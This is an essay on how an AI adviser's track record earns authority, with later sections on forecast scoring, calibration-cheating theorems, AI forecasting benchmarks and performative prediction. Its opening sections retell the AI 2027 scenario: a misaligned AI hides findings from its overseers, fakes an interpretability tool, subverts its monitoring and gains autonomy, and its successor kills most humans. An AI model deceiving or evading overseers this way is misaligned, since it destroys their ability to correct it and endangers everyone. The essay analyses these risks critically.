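# How an AI adviser's record of correct predictions and good advice earns it authority, and how that authority can protect bad advice

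## Agent-5 and the kinds of trust an adviser can earn

An adviser's record consists of its past forecasts and recommendations and how they turned out. Non-experts rely heavily on this record because it is often the only evidence about the adviser that they can understand. A good record makes people believe the adviser more and check it less, and it puts anyone who contradicts the adviser at a disadvantage. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI fear an extreme case in which officials no longer examine an AI's recommendations because it has been right so often, even though its goals differ from theirs.

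*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case month by month. The scenario, published on 3 April 2025, starts in mid-2025 and splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, an AI gains the confidence of the US government, and its successor kills nearly all humans in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, a small group of people keeps control of the AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote the scenario with him, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned the material into a story.

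The five meant it as a prediction. In the web version of *AI 2027* they give "predictive accuracy" as their goal and deny that they are recommending anything. They report about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A note they added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. For the part that matters here they claim much less. Once the AIs surpass the best humans in most fields, they write, guessing an AI's strategy is like guessing the chess moves of a much better player. So the race ending is no evidence that real officials would behave like the fictional ones. Its use is that it spells out the steps, and a reader can ask at each one what the officials had seen and what they could fairly conclude from it. (The authors, as it happens, ask for credence partly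 on the strength of their own record. They point to a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and to Lifland's first place on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.)

### Agent-5's rise

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AIs to build the next, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, about two months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its aims differ from those of the people it should serve. This happened because the company rewarded success at difficult tasks in training and, outside a narrow range of checkable matters, could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. OpenBrain's safety researchers find worrying signs, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The researchers ask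 the Committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, but in the race ending it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-5 has learned from the company's messages and email which findings would make the Committee slow down sharply, and it prevents them from appearing. It also knows what would make the Committee trust it more, and supplies that quickly and in polished form. It produces a fake interpretability tool, supposedly a means of reading an AI's thoughts from its inner workings, which gives accurate results in every test case and then falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are benign. It also promises that with more autonomy it could run power plants better, develop profitable products, help OpenBrain get through the bureaucracy and win the arms race with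 China. The Committee is jubilant, and OpenBrain grants the autonomy. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that the Committee was not hard to persuade, since it had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and China was only a few months behind. No official tests Agent-5's advice during November by following it and seeing how it works out.

In December, Agent-5 begins to earn trust through its performance and "wins more autonomy as it gradually proves its value to the administration". Access is restricted, but leading legislators, Cabinet officials and senior commanders can now consult it directly, over video calls with charismatic avatars, and almost all of them do so for hours every day. They find it better than any human at explaining complicated issues, and better than they are at finding strategies for their own goals. They come to depend on it so much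 that losing access would feel like losing their laptop and their best friend at once, and officials who refuse to use it fall behind rivals who do. Agent-5 also begins to slant its advice and to trade favours between officials. A few people notice that it seems to play down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests. But their evidence is circumstantial, and the public remembers earlier warnings of AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes that never came true, so hardly anyone listens.

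In mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It has completely subverted the system that monitors it, and the economy is booming. Agent-5 then convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, and promises a way to counter them within a few months. The Chinese AIs are making the same argument in Beijing. The top US commanders put aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop.

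In 2029 the two countries agree to a peace that their AIs proposed. Under the agreement, a jointly designed system called Consensus-1 replaces Agent-5 and inherits the distorted aims of both sides' AIs. Public trust grows with every week that passes without "dramatic AI treachery", although an AI that planned to betray people later would also behave well until then. Consensus-1 waits until 2030 to release its biological weapons.

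### How much of this is competence?

Kokotajlo and colleagues never list Agent-5's forecasts alongside their outcomes. They mention predictive skill in an appendix on persuasion, as one of several advantages: Agent-5 can give better and faster advice than any other lobbyist, reacts more quickly to new developments, and is "better at predicting how they'll play out". The closest thing to a scored test is in a footnote on military uses, where Agent-5 is by far the best strategist the US has in every wargame and simulation. Those results measure its success in simulated wars rather than the accuracy of its forecasts. Using the scenario as a case of authority earned through correct predictions therefore requires assuming much that it doesn't state.

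From December 2027 onwards, Agent-5 earns some of its trust through demonstrated competence. Officials bring it problems and get good answers, the software it designs lives up to the hype, and GDP climbs. An official who concluded from this that Agent-5 was extraordinarily capable would be right. But people also trust Agent-5 for reasons other than its record. It is better company than any human. Rivalry with China was already weighing on the Committee in October, before Agent-5 existed, and would have pushed it towards the faster option whoever was advising. People also want to believe that Agent-5 is safe. After the 6–4 vote, OpenBrain's leaders are "all-too-easily convinced" that they have dealt with the risk, and many important people already accept a story in which Agent-5 deserves their trust.

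In the appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues make the stronger claim that the plot does not depend on assuming a superintelligent AI could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 does "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", only very well, and they think the story would hold up even if its skill at politics, strategy and charm were no better than a typical corporate lobbyist's. This is easy to accept for November 2027, because the Committee mostly needs a reason to go on doing what it has already voted for. It is harder to accept for mid-2028. Typical lobbyists do not get almost every recommendation accepted, and Agent-5 seems to manage it because its help keeps working. One can imagine the story with a charmless Agent-5, but it is much less clear why officials would still be following its advice in 2028 if the advice had gone badly.

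In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, starts again from weaker systems whose reasoning humans can read, and works up to Safer-3 and Safer-4, which do serve their American overseers. OpenBrain's chief executive runs most of his decisions by Safer-3, and the President asks it about geopolitics. Safer-4 manages the economic transition "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced", and Kokotajlo and colleagues use the same words for Agent-5 in the race ending. Meanwhile China's DeepCent-2, which is misaligned, has also had time to prove its worth to its government, and has produced mountains of convincing evidence that it is trustworthy. An official who looked only at how well the advice had worked could not tell which sort of adviser he had. Kokotajlo and colleagues built the story that way, and a real misaligned system might be clumsier. But the story is coherent, because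 both sorts of adviser would have reason to deliver good results at that stage.

### What there is to trust

Part of the difficulty is that "trusting Agent-5" covers several things. The warning about Chinese weapons is a forecast to the extent that it concerns what China will soon be able to do. A forecast is a statement, usually with a probability attached, about an event that people will later see happen or not happen. The proposal to let Agent-5 build the response, with humans out of the loop, is a recommendation, meaning advice to take one action rather than another. To get from the warning to the proposal, the commanders need forecasts of what would follow if they armed and if they held back. They also need to choose their aims, since a country that wants to win an arms race should act differently from one that wants to avoid it. By 2029 both countries are heavily armed with new weapons.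 The warning has come true, partly because each side acted on it, and it would count as correct in a record of Agent-5's forecasts, but that doesn't settle whether the advice was good.

Believing an adviser is also different from letting it decide. In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 lays out several strategies towards China, including a deal that would leave more room for caution. The President listens, consults his advisers and the Committee, and chooses to race, so the decision remains his. In the race ending, OpenBrain gives Agent-5 outright autonomy in some areas, while on the largest questions officials keep the right to refuse its recommendations but "almost always" accept them. That rate doesn't show whether they are deciding or deferring. They are still deciding if they have gone through the reasons and agree, but they are deferring if they adopt Agent-5's judgment because it is Agent-5's,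 without checking the reasons. If they defer often enough, their right to refuse is a formality.

Then there is the matter of which qualities in the adviser people are trusting. Management research has a widely used way of taking this apart. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. How far one person trusts another depends partly on a general propensity to trust, and partly on how that person perceives three qualities in the other:

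- Ability is skill within some particular domain.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

An adviser's ability, integrity and benevolence can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a possible mentor who is highly able and known for his integrity but has no particular attachment to the junior employee he would advise. If she confides a mistake to him, he may use the information in whatever way helps the company most, at her expense. A kind mentor without ability could do her just as much harm by telling the wrong people.

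An adviser's competence, meaning its capacity to judge correctly and find actions that work, belongs under ability. Honesty, the disposition to report what one believes even where a false or partial report would serve one better, belongs under integrity. A misaligned adviser lacks benevolence because it works for something other than the good of the people it advises. Agent-5 has great ability and no benevolence. Its integrity is conditional, since it mostly follows the rules and breaks them only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. It can often tell the truth without harming its own aims. The safety case that opens the way to its public release correctly shows that it would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors. In December 2027 its few critics notice that it plays down arguments against its own interests, which an adviser could do without saying anything false.

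Mayer and colleagues built the model for one person trusting another inside an organisation, and their article leaves its propositions for others to test. The model applies only if the trusted party seems to act with a will of its own, but officials who talk to Agent-5 for hours a day would presumably think it does.

Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from the act of taking a risk on someone, and hold that people act only when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. That perceived risk includes gains and losses that have nothing to do with the other party's character, such as those from the rivalry with China. Because DeepCent is a few months behind, holding back looks dangerous to the Committee, and the same amount of trust is now enough for it to give Agent-5 more power, even though DeepCent's position is no reason to think better of Agent-5.

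In the model, when someone takes a risk on another party and it turns out well, they also think better of that party the next time. Mayer and colleagues allow the credit to go to ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on the situation. They want to add "trust them to do what?" to the question "Do you trust them?", because skill at one job may not carry over to a dissimilar one. OpenBrain's AIs, for example, earn their reputation in AI research and end up in military command. Credit that spreads from ability to motives is harder to notice. After Agent-5 has served an official well for six months, he will probably think that it is clever, that it tells him the truth and that it is on his side, but a good record may not show all three.

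## What a record of forecasts can prove

Agent-5's cleverness ought to be the easiest of its qualities for an official to check, because an adviser that attaches probabilities to events leaves a record that anyone can score later, whatever its motives. But to conclude much about its skill, people need the right kind of score and many more forecasts than most would guess. They also need to know how the record was produced, because a forecaster who knows nothing can end up with an excellent record.

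### Scoring a forecast

Suppose Anna and Ben each give probabilities for the same ten events, and seven of the ten happen. A common way to compare them is the Brier score, which is the average of the squared gaps between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

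Anna says 70% every time. She scores 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the seven events that happened and 0.7² = 0.49 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. Ben says 90% for the seven events that happened and 10% for the three that didn't. He misses by 0.1 each time, so his average is 0.1² = 0.01.

Anna's forecasts are perfectly calibrated: events that she put at 70% happened 70% of the time. Ben's are slightly off, since the events he put at 90% always happened and the ones he put at 10% never did. (Ten events are far too few to hold this against him. Seven events with a true probability of 90% will all happen almost half the time.) He beats her because he could tell the events that would happen from the events that wouldn't, an ability that statisticians call resolution or discrimination. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits exactly into these parts:

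Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the events, and with seven in ten happening it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The other two terms depend on grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and the overall rate of 70%. Anna's score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and Ben's is 0.01 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.01.

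So calibration is easy to achieve. Anna only had to know that about seven in ten events of this sort happen. Resolution is harder, but superforecasters have a lot of it. These are people who have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

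The Brier score also gives a forecaster who wants a good score an incentive to state the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and states q, her expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This equals 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.7. A simple count of correct calls doesn't give her this incentive, because it treats 51% and 99% alike.

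Neither method tells us much unless we know how hard the questions were. As Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun would rise. On tosses of a fair coin, even the best forecaster can't expect a Brier score better than 0.25. Serious tests therefore compare forecasters with one another, preferably on the same questions.

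### How many forecasts it takes

Imagine an official whose adviser is right either 80% or 70% of the time on yes/no calls, and who begins with even odds between the two. A correct call is 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 times as likely from an 80% adviser, so it multiplies the odds by 1.14. A wrong call multiplies them by 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. With logarithms he can add instead of multiplying: a correct call adds 0.13353 and a wrong one subtracts 0.40547. If the adviser really is the 80% one, the average gain per call is

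0.8 × 0.13353 − 0.2 × 0.40547 = 0.02573

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a total of ln 20 = 2.9957, and 2.9957 / 0.02573 is about 116. At one call a week he would need more than two years. The same calculation for other pairs shows how steeply the number rises as the two advisers get closer:

| An 80% adviser against one who is right | Calls needed, on average, for odds of 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 16 |
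| 60% of the time | 33 |
| 70% of the time | 116 |
| 75% of the time | 428 |

A few calls can expose a guesser, but telling a very good adviser from a fairly good one takes many more. Ten correct calls in a row would impress most people, but if the odds that an adviser is right 80% of the time rather than 70% start out even, those ten calls raise them only to 3.8 to 1. The figure of 116 calls is an average, and after that many, about one in ten advisers who are right 80% of the time will still have a record that fits 70% better.

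All this assumes that the calls are independent, and an adviser's calls often aren't. Many may depend on how one war or one economy develops. If every pair of calls has a correlation of 0.1, then n calls carry about as much information about the adviser's accuracy as n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent ones, so the official's 116 calls are equivalent to about nine. In *AI 2027*, officials talk to Agent-5 for hours every day, and within a month they could probably check hundreds of its small, short-term predictions, but they would see far fewer on the scale of its warning about Chinese weapons.

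Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. If 1% of an adviser's recommendations led to disaster, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making 300 without one. So 300 recommendations without a disaster rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only disaster rates above 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after n trials without a disaster the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 recommendations without a disaster. The rule also assumes that the next recommendation resembles the earlier ones in its stakes and in how the adviser behaves. An adviser like Consensus-1, which is waiting for the right moment to behave differently, breaks that assumption.

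### Good records without knowledge

An old fraud produces a perfect record without any skill. A swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a certain stock will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The next week, he writes only to the 512 who got the correct tip and splits them the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct tips in a row. The evidence looks overwhelming to her, because an adviser who is right 80% of the time is 110 times as likely to get ten in a row as one who guesses. But she saw only ten of the 2,046 tips the swindler sent, and half of the 2,046 were wrong.

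This can happen without cheating. If 1,024 honest people guess, on average one of them will get all ten right, and people will hear about that one. In 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that one of the developers behind Preseen, an AI forecasting startup, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. On fair bets, a gambler without skill has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying his money that much, because with a better chance he would come out ahead on average. Millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, so luck alone could in principle produce a few such winners. Skill still seems the more likely explanation, because few people would gamble that aggressively and the AIs that Astral Codex Ten describes spread their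 bets over hundreds of markets a week. But since nobody writes about the accounts that lost everything, the size of the gain is weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

AI makes this kind of selection easier. A developer can wipe a bot's memory, give it a snapshot of old data and rerun it on past questions as often as he likes. If he tries a thousand versions and shows customers only the one that did best, he is doing much the same thing as the swindler, perhaps without realizing it.

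Keeping every forecast and fixing the list of forecasters in advance prevents selection, but a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still become calibrated about rain, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). In a simplified version of their argument, the forecaster uses only the values 0%, 10%, 20%, up to 100%, and tallies how often it rained when he used each one. His 0% forecasts can't have been too high, and his 100% forecasts can't have been too low. So there must be either a value with no error so far, which he can use today, or two neighbouring values, say 40% and 50%, where the lower one has been too low and the higher one too high. In that case he chooses between the two with a weighted coin. If it rains, saying 40% would worsen his record and saying 50% would improve it, and if it stays dry the reverse is true. With the right weights,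 the expected effects nearly cancel in either weather, and over the long run his forecasts match the frequencies to within about the width of the steps.

The forecaster needs the coin because, without it, an adversary who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever he said less than 50% and keep it sunny whenever he said more, and he would fail badly. The proof requires only that the weather doesn't respond to the day's toss. His forecasts are still of little use for planning. If it rains on seven days in ten in no particular pattern, he will end up forecasting roughly the base rate, as Anna did, with no resolution.

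Alvaro Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, extended the result to a very wide class of pass-or-fail tests. The tester fixes the test in advance, ends it after a set number of periods, and judges only by the forecasts and the outcomes. Someone who knows the true probabilities must have a chance of, say, 95% of passing, whatever the true process is. Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the true process can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

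His proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities Nature was using to choose the outcomes, he could report them and pass, whatever they were, because the test is fair to experts. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a single randomised strategy would do just as well against everything Nature could do, even though the forecaster doesn't know those probabilities.

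The theorem doesn't imply that ignorant forecasters can get low Brier scores on hard questions. It covers only tests that a true expert would pass, and an expert on coin tosses would fail a test that demanded a score below 0.1. The theorem also proves only that a strategy for passing exists, not that the strategy is practical to compute. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster can cheat only by solving problems thought to be computationally intractable. Human charlatans are therefore unlikely to be able to cheat it, and presumably the same is true of today's AIs.

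Other replies change what the tester is allowed to do. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, let the tester compare two forecasters. If one of them knows the true probabilities, the tester can identify that forecaster within a fixed time by checking which one gave more probability to what happened, unless their forecasts were almost the same. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check whether each forecaster is still calibrated when the tester sorts events by the other's forecasts. Anna would fail this test. Her 70% forecasts look fine on their own, but of the events she put at 70%, all those Ben put at 90% happened and none of those he put at 10% did.

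Another approach is to restrict the processes a forecaster might face. Sandroni's forecaster has to cope with every conceivable process, including ones that never settle into a pattern. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers only processes that someone could learn from data. The forecaster names a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies, and is then tested on that prediction. An expert passes, and an ignorant forecaster can't fake the knowledge needed to pass. This test suits weather or insurance claims better than a crisis between two countries racing to build new weapons.

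Comparison seems the more useful remedy for an official, but he needs someone to compare the adviser with. Even then, one forecaster can do better than another when both are ignorant. If an AI were far ahead of every other source, as Agent-5 is, he could learn that it was better than the rest without learning how close it came to the truth.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

The main public tests of AI forecasters are comparative. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI notes that the models therefore can't have seen the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as economic statistics and share prices, and half are "market" questions taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

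In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The figure is 14% to 16% for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it, because a test with too little data would also fail to find a difference. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

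The comparison includes little human data. According to *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), 39 superforecasters made forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and their results are based on 521 dataset questions and 57 market questions. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that the newest AIs answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts everyone's Brier score for question difficulty. The institute warns that this extrapolation gets less reliable with time, and has promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

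Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that sample worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also admits that the age of the human sample is a problem. An earlier Good Judgment piece, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, complained that the benchmark uses only yes/no questions, when most of Good Judgment's clients need probabilities for a range of outcomes.

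On market questions, ForecastBench gives both human and AI forecasters the market's price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus calculated in August 2026 that submitting this price unchanged would do at least as well as 75% of the entries on the leaderboard. Of 527 forecasters with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests. The correction addresses the selection problem, since among so many entries a couple will look better than the market by luck. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Others had singled out those two before Dominus ran the analysis, so each can fairly be tested alone, and in those tests both beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

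An adviser that passes on market prices can therefore have an accurate record while telling an official nothing he couldn't have looked up. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions in which an AI forecaster matched the market after relying heavily, by its own account, on market prices.

The more famous result is from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. On 5 September 2026 AIs took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, the first time an AI had won. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

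A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the humans and two of the AIs from the spring top ten were in the top ten of the summer standings in July. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that had done well in spring, had dropped to 40th. The humans who enter are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to those of exhibition matches.

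Metaculus also runs a stricter contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", faces a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026) that the Pros had won by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened, so a lead of 0.26 means that the Pros typically gave the outcome about 0.3% more probability than the bots did. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros led by 20.03 points, or about 22% more probability.

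Sample size limits this comparison too. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* reports that the Pros won the spring 2026 round by 1.25 points on the 99 questions the two teams shared. The 95% confidence interval ran from a Pro lead of 4.87 to a bot lead of 2.37, so either team could have been modestly better without the test detecting it. Together, the ForecastBench and Metaculus results suggest that the best AI systems are about level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, and nobody has shown that the AI systems are clearly ahead.

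Most of the top systems are not the chatbots that people use every day. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters it, gets forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning and choose a final number. The plain models that ForecastBench runs as a baseline do far worse. On an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50 points, Dominus puts them at 51.5 on market questions when they don't see the market price and 68.1 when they do, below the 70.9 they would get by copying the price.

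Those baseline figures cover about 30 rounds and so include older models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, another post from 2026, estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top humans by the end of the year. The same post treats conditional, causal and long-range forecasts as open problems. Metaculus (2026), which runs the major models on one standard prompt, had projected in February that they could pass its Pros by mid-2027. Until general models catch up, an official who asks a general chatbot for a forecast shouldn't credit it with the record of a specialised system that uses the same model. Even Cassi's customers have to check which version they are getting, because the company keeps changing its system and the version that came close to beating the market was the entry of 10 May 2026.

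## Why accurate forecasts do not guarantee good advice

Even the right version of Cassi's system gives a customer only forecasts, and officials usually want to know what to do. Suppose a government fears that a neighbouring country will attack within the year, and a forecaster with an excellent record puts the chance of war at 11%. That figure alone doesn't determine whether the government should call up its reservists. The decision depends on what would follow from each choice and on the government's aims, as it did with Agent-5's warning about Chinese weapons. Telling the Future suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them.

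### The action nobody took

Some advice is easy to score. If an adviser tells you to take an umbrella, you can check later whether it rained, and taking the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on how to reward honest advice, proposes scoring such recommendations by how well the recommended action would have suited what actually happened. This method doesn't work when the action affects the outcome and people see only the outcome of the action they chose. If the government mobilises and no war comes, nobody finds out whether war would have come otherwise, so an adviser who claims that mobilising prevented a war can't be proved wrong.

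One might hope to get round this by comparing many years in which governments mobilised with many in which they didn't. Suppose the chances for the coming year are these:

| | Tense year (30% likely) | Calm year (70% likely) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the government mobilises | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of war if it mobilises | 30% | 1% |
| Chance of war if it doesn't | 40% | 2% |

Mobilising makes war less likely in both kinds of year. But suppose someone asks in January, "If the government mobilises this year, will there be a war?" This calls for a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another happens, and the right answer is

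(0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 23%

The same calculation for years without mobilisation gives 5%. Both forecasts are correct and would score well under any scoring method, and an official who took them as advice would leave the reservists at home. They differ so much because governments mostly mobilise in tense years, when war is more likely anyway. The official needs a causal forecast, which gives the chance of war if he mobilises whether or not the year is tense. That chance is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 9.7%, against 13.4% if he never mobilises.

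Astral Codex Ten describes the same problem with elections. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then persist, so a forecast that the economy will be bad if they win can be correct even if electing them doesn't hurt it. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested building the causal forecast from many conditional ones, one for each combination of relevant factors. In the example above, separate forecasts for tense and calm years would be enough. Ten yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for human forecasters but feasible for an AI. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on including the right factors. If the signs of tension appear only in intelligence reports that the adviser never sees, its answer will still be wrong.

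Forecasting companies recognise the distinction. FutureSearch's software documentation page *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a separate function when they control the condition. But customers still see only the outcome of the option they choose, so that function's answer is no easier to check.

AI's strong results on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to conditional ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions in about 2025, they did significantly worse and seemed not to fully understand the idea. In 2026 the institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that AIs were probably still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but that they expected gradual improvement. The researchers were preparing a new benchmark.

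*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization in which players build rival empires, because a game can be run more than once from the same point. The researchers stop a game at turn 60, give the forecaster a written report on it, and ask about later turns, up to turn 270. For causal questions, they copy the saved game, change one thing, and play on from there. So far they have tried two changes, switching an empire's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. On average, each of the nine AI models they compared forecast the altered game more accurately when told about the change, with gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

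Lee and colleagues also checked whether the word "if" alone was affecting the answers. With an empty condition, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.165, almost the same as its 0.169 without any condition. With the real switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. So a model can take an intervention into account and still forecast badly. They call this part of their work a demonstration, since it covers only two interventions, and the computer-run empires follow fixed rules. A real neighbour would be watching the reservists and might change its plans.

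### Forecasts that change the outcome

Governments, investors and voters react to forecasts about them, unlike the empires in Freeciv, which never receive any. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for cases where making a prediction changes the outcome, so that the prediction becomes false or fulfils itself. For example, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that price estimates on the property website Zillow directly affect what houses sell for. A traffic forecast can instead make itself false, because drivers avoid roads where they expect a jam.

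The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would disturb the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field's history, recounts the reply that three scholars gave in the 1950s. Let f(p) be the chance of an event after a forecaster has publicly given it probability p. If f is continuous, then f(p) = p for some p, because the true chance can't be lower than the forecast at p = 0 or higher than it at p = 1. If the forecaster announces this p, the forecast will be right even after the announcement has had its effect.

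However, more than one forecast may prove accurate once people act on it. For example, a bank might have a 10% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm and a 97% chance if they all rush to withdraw their money, which they would do if a trusted adviser put the chance of failure above 50%. Either 10% or 97% would be an accurate forecast. The adviser's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if it says 10% and 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029 if it says 97%. An adviser that cared only about its score would therefore say 97%, and the bank would probably fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that shape events and still pass demanding tests of calibration, and warns that such predictions aren't always desirable.

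If an adviser warns of a war and the government prevents it by acting on the warning, the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful. Other forecasts come true partly because officials act on them. Tournament forecasters mostly avoid both problems because their forecasts have little influence on events. Once officials follow an adviser closely, its later successes are partly its own doing, so people can't simply add them to the successes it had when nobody was listening.

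### Distant outcomes and unfamiliar subjects

Many important decisions take years or decades to show their results, and by then the official who took the advice has retired and the AI adviser has been updated many times. Public forecasting tests provide little evidence about such long-term advice. Only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and Good Judgment points out that these are mostly the shortest-term questions and those drawn from data series, whereas its own clients ask about new situations with little data. Astral Codex Ten mentions one encouraging study of forecasts over 25 years, but its forecasters were human.

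The AI models that forecast best over short ranges are not always the best over long ones. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked 28 models for a range of possible values for quantities such as the size of an empire's treasury. They compared each model's accuracy with its general capability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. More capable models did better at 30 turns ahead, with a rank correlation of +0.67 (1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other). They did worse at 210 turns ahead, with a correlation of −0.42, although the uncertainty is large and the 95% interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02.

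The problem seems to arise when growth speeds up and then stops. More capable models detect the acceleration and extrapolate it further, so their high estimates are much too high when the growth ends. In 50 simulated epidemics, where infections grew exponentially until the authorities intervened, the correlation was −0.62. When the series grew linearly before the same kind of drop, it was +0.61. The pattern also appeared in 1,339 seasonal measles outbreaks in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962, where the correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead.

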